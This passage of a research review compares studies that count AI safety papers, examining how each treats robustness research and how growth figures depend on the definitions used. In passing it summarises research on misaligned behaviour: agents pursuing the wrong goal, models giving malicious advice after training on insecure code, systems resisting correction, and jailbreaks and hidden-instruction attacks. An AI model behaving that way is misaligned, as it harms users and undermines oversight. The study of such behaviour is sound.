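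By this method, 2,874 papers are pure safety, 2,959 are pure ethics and 609 are mixed. Pure safety papers make up 2.8% of the original collection, or 3.4% with the mixed papers added. Roytburg and Miller don't divide the safety papers by topic, so readers can't subtract robustness from the total, whereas *Whose Safety?* has a separate class for reliability. Roytburg and Miller's yearly figures combine safety and ethics, and rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

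The treatment of robustness could also affect Roytburg and Miller's main finding, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If many of the pure safety papers are about detecting out-of-distribution images, part of the divide may be between computer vision and fairness research. People who worry about catastrophic risk might then be closer to people who worry about bias, or further from them, than the figure suggests. In the published 2026 version, Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that dividing the fields differently could change their numbers.

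### "Safe", "robust" or "align"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, combined a very short word list with human reading. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed at least one word from a list of general terms such as "system", "data" and "model", a requirement that would exclude very few papers.

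They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential safety papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, or about 14%.

The published search terms look far too broad to produce only 2,666 papers. CSET found the word "robustness" in AI papers from 8,758 citation clusters, so at least 8,758 AI papers contain it. The databases differ, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also searched for two other word stems and describe no further limit. It is therefore unclear how they got so few papers, or whether any unreported step favoured some topics over others.

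Their rules for keeping a paper were stricter. It had to focus mainly on AI, be useful beyond one narrow application, and include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in its motivation. The last rule, if applied strictly, would exclude a paper that used "robust" only to advertise a new method.

They seem to have applied it loosely. One of their two well-cited examples for changing data distributions is about domain-adversarial training, which adapts a model to unlabelled data from a new source. Researchers usually justify that method by the cost of labelling data. One of the four groups of terms in their vocabulary map is about supervised learning, with methods such as random forests and support vector machines, and concerns such as accuracy and generalisation performance.

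Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks that the 383 papers address into eight types. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification (wrong requirements or design choices)
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes misaligned goals
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions (data that change over time)
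8. undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction

Three of the eight types concern robustness, though the boundaries between them are loose. The "noise and outliers" type includes mislabelled training data and corrupted images, but one of its examples is a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Domain adaptation appears under "non-stationary distributions". Papers on distribution shift are therefore spread across at least two types, so the subject is more common than the seventh-place ranking of "non-stationary distributions" suggests.

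### How much the search terms explain

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety naturally extends older safety engineering, such as that in aviation and nuclear power. Kasirzadeh (2025) made this argument to policymakers in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. She wrote that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, while the others focused on engineering challenges and cybersecurity.

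The review does show that a varied literature on present-day systems exists and that some of its authors describe their work as safety. It is much weaker evidence about proportions. Suppose that robustness makes up 30% of a field. Nearly all robustness papers contain a word beginning with "robust", so a search finds 80% of them, but it finds only 40% of the rest. The share of robustness among the papers found is then

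(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 46%.

Nobody has measured the real recall rates, but they probably differ in this direction. A paper on reward hacking or existential risk may use none of the three word stems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, though they acknowledge that much safety research first appears as preprints or on online forums. Their citation searches recovered some of this research, but supplied only 117 of the 2,783 papers they screened.

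They thought that bias in their own labelling would have little effect because there were so many papers. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to put borderline papers in the same category.

Kasirzadeh's summary also divides the papers too sharply. A study of a system that pursues the wrong goal fits even the narrowest definitions of AI safety, even if it never mentions extinction. Such studies are part of the fourth most common risk type in the review, and describing them as ordinary engineering exaggerates the contrast. Her policy proposals, such as compulsory tests of adversarial robustness in critical systems, don't depend on the share of papers on the subject.

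### The same reviewers with a different collection

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later study by the same pair, provides a rough test of how much the selection method matters. It compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and used no new search terms. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences. The safety papers are the earlier 383 and another 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, collected up to July 2025.

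They explored the collection with BERTopic, a program that turns each title and abstract into an embedding, groups similar ones, and names each group after its characteristic words. The groups were too coarse for a detailed comparison, so they used them only to help draw up categories. One of the two then labelled every paper by hand, using its title and abstract to assign up to three risks and up to three methods for reducing risk.

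Noise and outliers, the most common risk in the 2025 review, ranked sixth of eight in the new collection. System misspecification ranked first, and non-stationary distributions rose from seventh to third. The categories had changed slightly and the new collection covers later years, so how the papers were selected doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, a ranking that changes this much when reviewers collect papers differently is not a stable fact about the field.

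Generalisation doesn't have a group of its own. The table shows where the main robustness and generalisation labels fell.

| Label | Group | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Method: robustness | 217 |
| Adversarial training | Method: robustness | 131 |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Risk: non-stationary distributions | 140 |
| Data distribution shifts | Risk: non-stationary distributions | 119 |
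| Overfitting and over-optimisation | Risk: system misspecification | 134 |
| Small changes to inputs (perturbation attacks) | Risk: adversarial attacks | 130 |
| Brittle internal representations | Risk: noise and outliers | 127 |
| Low system performance | Risk: noise and outliers | 114 |

Overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data, is the standard example of a generalisation failure, but it falls under misspecification. Low system performance would hardly count as a safety topic under a definition like ETO's, which excludes work on general accuracy.

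In the new collection, the published counts for robustness risks (noise, attacks and non-stationary distributions) add up to 1,123 of the 3,507 risk labels, or 32%. Robustness is the largest group of methods, with 944 of 3,813 labels, or 25%. That group includes 202 labels for learning from fewer examples and for working with limited memory or computing power, which are mainly about efficiency. Without them, robustness is still the largest group, at 19%.

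Robustness is a large part of this literature, but calling the literature "largely ordinary robustness work" is an overstatement. The figures could be too high or too low because they depend on which organisations were chosen. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included general research groups such as Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, and excluded papers that didn't focus on safety. But their randomly chosen example for the risk of malicious deepfakes is *Consistency Models*, a 2023 paper on generating images faster. If many papers like that remain, the shares partly describe ordinary machine learning at large companies.

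Some robustness research is also in the ethics collection, labelled as fairness research. There, 78 papers have the label "fairness under distribution shift", while only 13 have the label for detecting unfamiliar data and withstanding distribution shifts. A study of a medical model that becomes less accurate for one group of patients when a hospital's population changes could count as fairness or robustness research. Its place in this collection depends on where the researchers published it.

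## Language models that sort conference papers, 2026

In 2026 two groups used language models instead of word lists to classify every paper at leading AI conferences by its title and abstract. Both put robustness research on ordinary models in a separate class from safety. In the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, in *Whose Safety?*, found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 at ten conferences.

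Silva and Oduro count 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020. Much of this growth is real, but its size depends heavily on whether robustness papers count as safety research. If Silva and Oduro had included the papers they classed as reliability research, the increase would probably have been between fourfold and elevenfold.

### Two counts of largely the same papers

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper whose abstract names Black communities. To test this they needed a count of the field. They collected 69,290 papers from four machine-learning conferences, three on language processing and three on AI ethics, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assign each paper to one of four classes:

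- ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- safety, which covers the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems
- reliability and explanation, for narrow or deployed models
- general machine learning, which takes everything else

The tracker's developers used almost the same four classes and an earlier DeepSeek model. The table shows the safety papers in each count. The tracker's 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

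| Year | Tracker | Share of accepted papers | Silva and Oduro | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |
| Total | 2,328 | 4.2% | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The two studies' shares are very close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, both include the same number of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (3,669, 4,998 and 6,619), so they almost certainly labelled the same ones. They also used similar definitions and models from the same company, so their labels probably contain many of the same mistakes.

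Neither count includes workshop papers or preprints, where a lot of safety research appears. The tracker's developers say their results show how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, and don't claim to measure the whole field.

### Image models on one side, language models on the other

*Whose Safety?* classifies adversarial robustness research as reliability when it is about narrow vision models, and as safety when it is about large language models or agents. Its safety count therefore includes a method for protecting a chatbot from altered prompts, but not one for protecting an image classifier from altered pictures.

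Silva and Oduro place research on generalisation even further from safety, in general machine learning, together with work on performance and efficiency. A paper on an image classifier that learns from photographs and has to recognise sketches might be put there or under reliability, depending on how its abstract describes the problem, but it would not count as safety in either case.

The rule leaves some cases open. A malware detector is neither a vision model nor a large language model, although the general definition of the reliability class suggests that it belongs in that class. "Agents" could mean language models that use software, or the small game-playing programs that researchers were already attacking in 2020. The rule covers only adversarial robustness, so it doesn't settle where to put a study of a language model that does badly on an unfamiliar dialect.

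The rule for interpretability is much looser. Research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if it was done on a toy model. So a 2020 paper explaining what the neurons in an image classifier respond to could count as safety, but one from the same year on fooling that classifier could not.

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because it matches the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action. They acknowledge that older research agendas, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, treat robustness as part of safety. The choice suits their purpose, which was to identify what falls within the companies' definition.

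The tracker's developers also restrict safety to frontier systems and misalignment. They published their prompt and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can check individual decisions. They count only 105 safety papers on all topics from 2020 to 2022, which implies that they excluded most robustness research on ordinary models. The early topic figures suggest that they may have included slightly more of it than Silva and Oduro did.

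### Why the first year is so small

In 2020 most research on attacks was about image classifiers. Many researchers now try to jailbreak chatbots, which means getting them to produce content that their developers trained them to refuse. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 might have used very similar techniques, but only the later paper counts as safety research.

The rule makes growth look faster because it removes the older robustness papers, which leaves very few safety papers in 2020, and keeps the newer ones. In the count by Silva and Oduro, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together had six papers in 2020 and about 770 in 2025.

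Because so few papers were counted in the first year, small changes to that count have a large effect on the measured growth. Counting another 34 papers in 2020, half a percent of all those accepted, would have halved the 38-fold increase. The tracker has the same problem. Its share of safety papers grew 25-fold from 2019 to 2026 but only 12-fold from 2020 to 2026, because nine papers from 2019 counted as safety.

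The later figures are more reliable because each study had at least 100 safety papers in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, safety's share rose about fourfold in both studies. This increase followed the release of ChatGPT and reflects a large amount of new research on language models.

Much of the new research comes from outside the established safety community. In the tracker's data, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Some of the newcomers may previously have published on the robustness of image models, though nobody has traced individual researchers to check.

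### Screening, then a test of centrality

Silva and Oduro labelled the papers in two stages. In the first, the model screened all 69,290 and kept any that seemed to be about ethics or safety. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety when it was unclear whether a paper belonged in one of those classes or in reliability or general machine learning. This produced 3,172 safety papers.

In the second stage, a later version of the model reread each of these abstracts with a longer prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of attacks on language models and on narrow models. It scored how central safety was to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as any other, and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the 990 papers that scored 1, which left 2,182.

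The model couldn't reclassify a paper at this stage. If it had misclassified a paper on a narrow vision model as safety research during screening, it would remove the paper from the count only if safety then seemed incidental. A paper whose abstract opened by stressing the dangers of attacks might well stay in the count.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Google's Gemma 4 repeat both stages on samples of papers, using the same prompts. The table gives the results, with the samples weighted to represent the whole collection. Kappa again corrects the agreement for chance.

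| Decision | Agreement | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ethics or safety, or drop | 98% | 0.89 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Central enough to confirm | 85% | 0.46 | 0.30–0.61 |

A kappa of 0.89 is very good, but it doesn't measure how well the models separate safety from robustness. The models disagreed on 2% of papers, or about 20 in every 1,000, and only 46 in every 1,000 were in the safety class after screening. If the disagreements were concentrated in that class, they could affect a large part of it. Both models also had the same instructions, so their agreement shows that they applied the rule in similar ways but doesn't show whether the rule is good.

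The kappa of 0.46 for centrality is only moderate. Silva and Oduro point out that kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other, and here 77% of the papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, is 0.79.

Their figures also show which way the models differed. Worked backwards, the formula for kappa gives a chance agreement of

(0.85 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72.

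If DeepSeek passed 77% of papers and Gemma passed a share q, chance agreement is 0.77q + 0.23(1 − q). This equals 0.72 when q is about 91%. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore be papers that Gemma would have kept and DeepSeek removed.

One of the two researchers read the papers the models disagreed on. On centrality, the researcher sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter count. On screening, the researcher sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that DeepSeek had wrongly kept, and some were about the security of narrow models. *Whose Safety?* doesn't make clear whether the researcher could see the models' labels. Nobody checked the papers the models agreed on.

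### How the centrality test affects growth

Silva and Oduro report that, each year, the share of papers passing the screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share they confirmed. They conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on how lenient the screen was.

They are right that safety's share grew on either measure, but the size of the increase differs greatly. The gap of 1.5 points is small compared with the confirmed share in 2025 (6.4%) but three times the confirmed share in 2020 (0.5%). Adding it to both years gives a fourfold rise, from about 2.0% to 7.9%, while the confirmed share alone rose 13-fold. The centrality test, the label with the weakest agreement, therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two increases.

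The test may well have removed those early papers correctly. A typical 2020 paper on adversarial examples doesn't discuss highly capable AI, so a reader using the narrow definition would probably reject it. But removing these papers means the 13-fold figure partly measures how often researchers present their work as being about highly capable AI, which has become much more common since 2020.

### Which topic was largest in 2020?

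The two studies seem to disagree about the early years. In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In the count by Silva and Oduro, interpretability made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and the whole group of topics that includes robustness made up 18%.

Those percentages represent 19 and six papers. Another 14 robustness papers would have put that group ahead, and 14 is only 0.2% of the 6,946 papers accepted that year. The order could easily reverse if the tracker's model accepted attacks on image classifiers slightly more readily, or if Silva and Oduro's centrality test removed a few papers that the tracker kept. The generous rule for interpretability in toy models would widen the gap in the same direction.

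The periods also differ. The tracker's developers describe three years together, so their statement could be true even if interpretability led in 2020 alone. Silva and Oduro mark any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, including 2020, as unstable. The disagreement is therefore poor evidence of what researchers were working on, though it shows how few papers decide the result.

The totals for the whole period also differ by topic, but adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in both counts. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for a total of 584. Silva and Oduro cover seven more conferences but have only 127 papers on adversarial robustness. They have 422 on red-teaming, for a total of 549.

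Most of the difference probably comes from how the models classified research on jailbreaks. A paper on finding jailbreaks automatically could reasonably count as either red-teaming or adversarial robustness. A commenter on another database of this kind, *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, complained that its "adversarial robustness" category was too coarse and suggested splitting it by type of jailbreak. Subtracting only the topic with "robustness" in its name would remove 13% of the tracker's safety papers and 6% of Silva and Oduro's, so anyone who wants to exclude robustness from either count needs to consider both topics.

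### Adding the reliability class

Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition can add the reliability class to safety. To test the effect of their own definition, they matched 4,317 papers by title and compared their screening labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had used keywords and a language model to separate safety from ethics. The table shows which screening labels Silva and Oduro gave to the 1,882 of these papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety.

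| Class after screening | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% | about 604 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | about 583 |
| Safety | 27.3% | about 514 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | about 181 |

Adding the reliability category to safety more than doubles the number of these papers included, from 514 to about 1,097, but still leaves out almost a third, which are in general machine learning. The two studies agree much more closely on ethics, where 81% of the papers kept the same label.

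Silva and Oduro say the papers in general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. That usually means training a system on recorded data to be cautious about actions the data don't cover. This is a response to distribution shift, so there is a good case for counting at least some of these papers as safety research under a broad definition. The 604 may also include papers on out-of-distribution generalisation, since "out-of-distribution" was one of Roytburg and Miller's keywords.

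The most direct test of the boundary would be to add the reliability papers to the safety papers year by year. Silva and Oduro give no total for the reliability class and plan to release their data when a publisher accepts the paper. However, the agreement figures allow a rough estimate. For the four-way choice, observed agreement was 0.95 and kappa was 0.85, so chance agreement was

(0.95 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.67.

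If both models used each label equally often, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of the four classes. Ethics had 7.5% of papers after screening and safety 4.6%. With r as the share for reliability, general machine learning has the remaining 87.9% − r, and

0.075² + 0.046² + r² + (0.879 − r)² ≈ 0.67.

This gives an r of about 7%, or 4,900 papers. Because the published figures are rounded, r could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%, and the sample of only 400 papers adds uncertainty. Even 4% would be about 2,800 papers, more than the entire confirmed safety class.

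The next table adds reliability to the confirmed safety papers. It assumes various shares for reliability, because the yearly figures are unknown.

| Reliability's share of accepted papers | Combined papers, 2020 | Combined papers, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| 4% in both years | 312 | 2,088 | 6.7-fold |
| 7% in both years | 520 | 2,693 | 5.2-fold |
| 10% in both years | 729 | 3,298 | 4.5-fold |
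| 4% rising to 10% | 312 | 3,298 | 10.6-fold |

Even in the last row, where reliability research grows quickly, the increase is less than a third of the published one. In the 7% row, reliability papers make up 93% of the combined total in 2020, so the 34 safety papers hardly affect the starting point. Accepted papers rose 2.9-fold over the same period, so the combined field's share of them would rise from 7.5% to 13.4%, which is substantial growth but far less than 13-fold.

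These totals are too high for a count that adds only robustness papers, because the reliability class also contains research on explanation, truthfulness and uncertainty. They also leave out generalisation papers, which are classed under general machine learning. The tracker's developers have published their data files, so a researcher could count the reliability papers by year and replace the assumed shares with real ones. Separating robustness from explanation would take another round of labelling.

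### Does robustness just measure capability?

Silva and Oduro also argue that keeping reliability separate stops general improvements in reliability from counting as safety. They cite Ren and colleagues, who tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. But the robustness results don't divide by whether the models work with vision or language.

The table shows the correlation between each robustness benchmark and general capability. Ren and colleagues measured capability by their combined capabilities score for language models, and by ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for vision models. A positive figure means more capable models tended to be more robust. The last column shows the result of applying Silva and Oduro's rule.

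| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation | Class under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that earlier vision models got wrong | 97.9% | Reliability |
| PGD on ImageNet | Tiny changes to an image, calculated to fool the model | −41.8% | Reliability |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% | Safety |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% | Safety |
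| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% | Safety |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% | Safety |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% | Safety |
| GCG | Strings of text, calculated to get round refusals | −28.4% | Safety |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The correlations for ImageNet-A and ANLI were well above that, so these two benchmarks measure little apart from general ability. AdvGLUE's correlation was close to the average. The original tasks, without the attacks, had a correlation of 61.7%, so adding the attacks didn't make the benchmark more distinct from general ability.

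PGD and GCG both find effective attacks by using the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. Ren and colleagues call them direct analogues, and resistance to neither improved with capability. Yet under Silva and Oduro's rule, a defence against PGD for an image classifier counts as reliability, while a defence against GCG for a chatbot and a paper that improves a language model's score on ANLI both count as safety.

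Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than attacks that adapt to the model. A photograph that fooled a model from 2019 may just be an ordinary hard photograph for a model from 2024, whereas PGD calculates new changes to an image for each model. This fits the vision results well but the language results less well, because the jailbreaks were also fixed sets that attackers had developed on other models. Another explanation is that a jailbreak tests whether a model will refuse a request, and better reasoning doesn't make a model more likely to refuse.

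The PGD figure also needs caution. Of the 64 vision models listed for that test, 52 are versions of four network designs, and developers had trained most of these versions to resist attacks of different strengths. Training a network to withstand stronger attacks usually reduces its ordinary accuracy. The negative correlation may therefore reflect this trade-off more than the effect of general progress, and it might be different among models that grew more capable over several years.

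### Responses to the safetywashing test

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to *Safetywashing*, accepts that the paper's correlations could change. It notes that a truthfulness benchmark had seemed less correlated with capability among weaker models than it did by 2024. The post recommends working on problems that greater capability won't solve by itself, and names jailbreak resistance as one that isn't strongly correlated with capability.

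Ren and colleagues warn that developers can pass off general progress as safety if a benchmark correlates highly with capability and has a high "slope", but their methods section doesn't define slope. A reader of the post objected that if it means the slope of a fitted line, then once the correlation is known, it only adds information about how widely scores vary between models. Reporting that variation directly would be clearer. The objection doesn't affect the correlations for robustness.

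Later research has made the link between safety and capability look less uniform. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found that the correlation between capability and misalignment weakened when the study included more models. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as general ability.

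The same audit found no significant link between resistance to jailbreaks and scores on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Both are forms of robustness to attack and count as safety under Silva and Oduro's rule, but a model may do well on one and badly on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not rank models in a similar order, though benchmarks of the same capability tended to. According to the study, this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as robustness may have several separate parts.

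Correlations with general ability are hard to use for deciding whether a whole topic belongs in a count, because the same topic can include ImageNet-A, at 97.9%, and PGD, at −41.8%. How researchers report results also matters. According to Ren and colleagues, early research on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later research moved away from them. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers commonly compare methods on the same underlying model, so an improvement is less likely to come from a better model. Papers that make this kind of comparison have a stronger claim to be safety research than their place in a reliability class would suggest.

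Applying the test consistently would also remove papers that both counts include. Two datasets used in research on overseeing advanced systems had high correlations, at 78% and 89%, as did the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. In Silva and Oduro's count, alignment training has 398 papers and scalable oversight has 113, together 23% of the safety total. Some of those papers surely measure something other than general ability, but so do some of the papers on image classifiers. Interpretability, the largest topic, was left out of the test because it had no well-established benchmarks.

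## The counts compared: six papers, field size and growth

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that yearly output of AI safety research grew about fourfold from 2018 to 2023 and made up about 2% of AI research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro found that yearly output grew 38-fold from 2020 to 2025 and that its share of conference papers rose 13-fold. The results differ mostly because the two studies define safety differently, but also because they cover different years and publications.

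### Six papers under different rules

Six well-known papers show where the definitions differ. All of them study how something a model learned in training carries over to new inputs.

- In "Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers to resist attacks, and found that simply stopping the training early gave about the same benefit as most of the newer methods.
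- "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" (2020), by Liu and colleagues, proposes a better way of flagging images unlike those a classifier was trained on.
- In "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for making models work on data from new sources, and found that none clearly beat careful ordinary training.
- "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, describes game-playing agents that stay skilful in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. One had learned to reach a coin at the end of each level, and still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else.
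- In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had weak models supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.
- "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reports that language models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

The table below applies four written rules to the papers' titles and abstracts, so the studies did not assign its labels. The first rule is the search Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran, before reading any papers, for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The second is CSET's search for 13 trustworthy-AI terms. CSET accepted "interpretable" as a match for interpretability, so it may have accepted other related words. The narrow definition is roughly the one used by both Silva and Oduro and the developers of the AI Safety Research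 Tracker.

| Paper | "Safe", "robust" or "align" | CSET's 13 terms | ETO's broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning | Found | Found if "robust" counts | In | Out (reliability) |
| Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection | Found | Found if "safely" counts | In | Out (reliability) |
| In Search of Lost Domain Generalization | Missed | Found if "fair" counts | Probably in | Out (general machine learning) |
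| Goal Misgeneralization | Missed | Missed | In | Probably in |
| Weak-to-Strong Generalization | Found | Found if "safe" or "reliably" counts | In | In |
| Emergent Misalignment | Found | Missed | In | In |

ETO and the tracker's developers publish their labels for individual papers, so anyone can check how their models actually classified these.

The broad and narrow definitions give the same result for "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" and "Emergent Misalignment", and probably for "Goal Misgeneralization". They give different results for all three papers from 2020, which helps explain why narrow counts start so low.

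None of the six papers passes every rule that researchers have used. A search of titles and abstracts for "AI safety" or "safe AI", the phrases that Azmi and colleagues chose, would miss all six, including "Emergent Misalignment", which few people would leave out of the field.

Toner and Acharya chose their clusters before the last three papers came out. The overfitting paper almost certainly belongs with the adversarial-examples research they counted. The other two papers from 2020 probably don't, because none of the search phrases were about unfamiliar data.

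The domain generalisation paper is the hardest to place under the broad definition, because papers that rely on benchmark gains are less likely to meet ETO's rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed that many such gains disappear in a fair comparison, so this rule hardly counts against their paper. It counts much more against the papers that proposed the methods, so a reader who followed ETO's rules closely could exclude those papers while including Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's.

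### How alignment papers about generalisation get lost

Word lists tend to leave out "generalisation" because it is so common, so an alignment paper on generalisation is counted only if it contains another word on the list.

"Goal Misgeneralization" shows how easily a keyword search can miss a relevant paper. The latest preprint's abstract describes agents that keep their capabilities but pursue the wrong goal, and doesn't mention safety, alignment or robustness. A search for "robust" would have found the first version, from 2021, which was titled "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", but the switch to more precise terminology made the paper harder to find.

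The titles of the other two alignment papers cause similar trouble. "Misalignment" doesn't begin with "align", so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search would find "Emergent Misalignment" only because its abstract contains "alignment". The full title of the OpenAI paper is "Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision", which sounds like research on making models more capable. The abstract explains the connection with alignment, but ETO's classifier sometimes has only a title, and would probably reject this paper based on its title alone.

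CSET's 13 search terms don't include "alignment". On the most generous reading, the search would find all three papers from 2020 and miss two of the three alignment papers. It would find the domain generalisation paper because the word "fair" appears in the abstract, where it describes comparisons between methods rather than the treatment of people.

Adding keywords helps find some papers but also brings in many others. Roytburg and Miller's list includes "out-of-distribution", so it would find "Goal Misgeneralization", along with the energy-based detector paper and many other papers on image recognition, which their language model would then have to sort. None of their printed robustness keywords appears in the abstract of the overfitting paper.

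A language model given a written definition can recognise an alignment paper that uses unusual words, but it may still misclassify the paper on the coin-seeking agent. Silva and Oduro class work on generalisation as general machine learning, and a model might do the same with this paper. Their centrality test could also exclude the paper, since its abstract is about an agent that navigates to the wrong place.

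Anyone who builds a word list could test it on a few dozen papers like these before counting anything, as long as the papers don't come from the surveys that supplied the words.

### All the main counts

The next table lists the main counts. Growth is the change in yearly output from the first year to the last, unless the entry gives other years. A dash means there is no comparable figure, and "about" marks figures that are rounded or calculated from other published numbers.

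| Count | Corpus | Years | Adversarial work | Distribution shift | Papers | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Eight clusters in CSET's Map of Science | Up to 2021 | In | Mostly out; no search phrase | 15,197 | 0.80% of AI papers | – |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2.3 million AI papers | 2010–2021 | In if it contains one of 13 terms | Same rule | 322,209 | 14% | Faster than AI research |
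| Toney and Probasco | 18 clusters in the Map of Science | Five years | In; six clusters on attacks | Mostly out; no cluster of its own | 29,858 | – | – |
| ETO, safety | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | In | In | About 45,000 | About 2% | 4.1-fold |
| ETO, safety | English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | In | In | About 55,600 | About 3% | About 2.6-fold in ten leading countries |
| ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* | English-language articles | 2019–2024 | The subject of the count | Out | About 33,400 | About 1.8% | About 1.7-fold in ten leading countries |
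| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | 1995–2025 | In if it uses "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Same rule | 608 | – | 4.2-fold, 2021–2024 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 venues | 2020–2025 | In if it matches a keyword; "adversarial examples" not printed | In if it matches a keyword | 3,483 | 3.4% | – |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Scopus and Web of Science | Up to 2023 | In if the motivation is safe AI | Same rule | 383 | – | – |
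| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | The 383 papers and 1,397 more, mostly from 35 organisations | Up to 2025 | In | In | 1,780 | – | – |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | Mostly limited to frontier systems | Mostly out | 2,328 | 4.2% | Share up 25-fold |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | In for language models and agents; out for vision models | Mostly out | 2,182 | 3.1% | 38-fold; share up 13-fold |

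The largest total is about 840 times the smallest, but one comes from a word search and the other from a reading list, so we can learn little about definitions from the ratio. The shares are also hard to compare because each is a percentage of something different.

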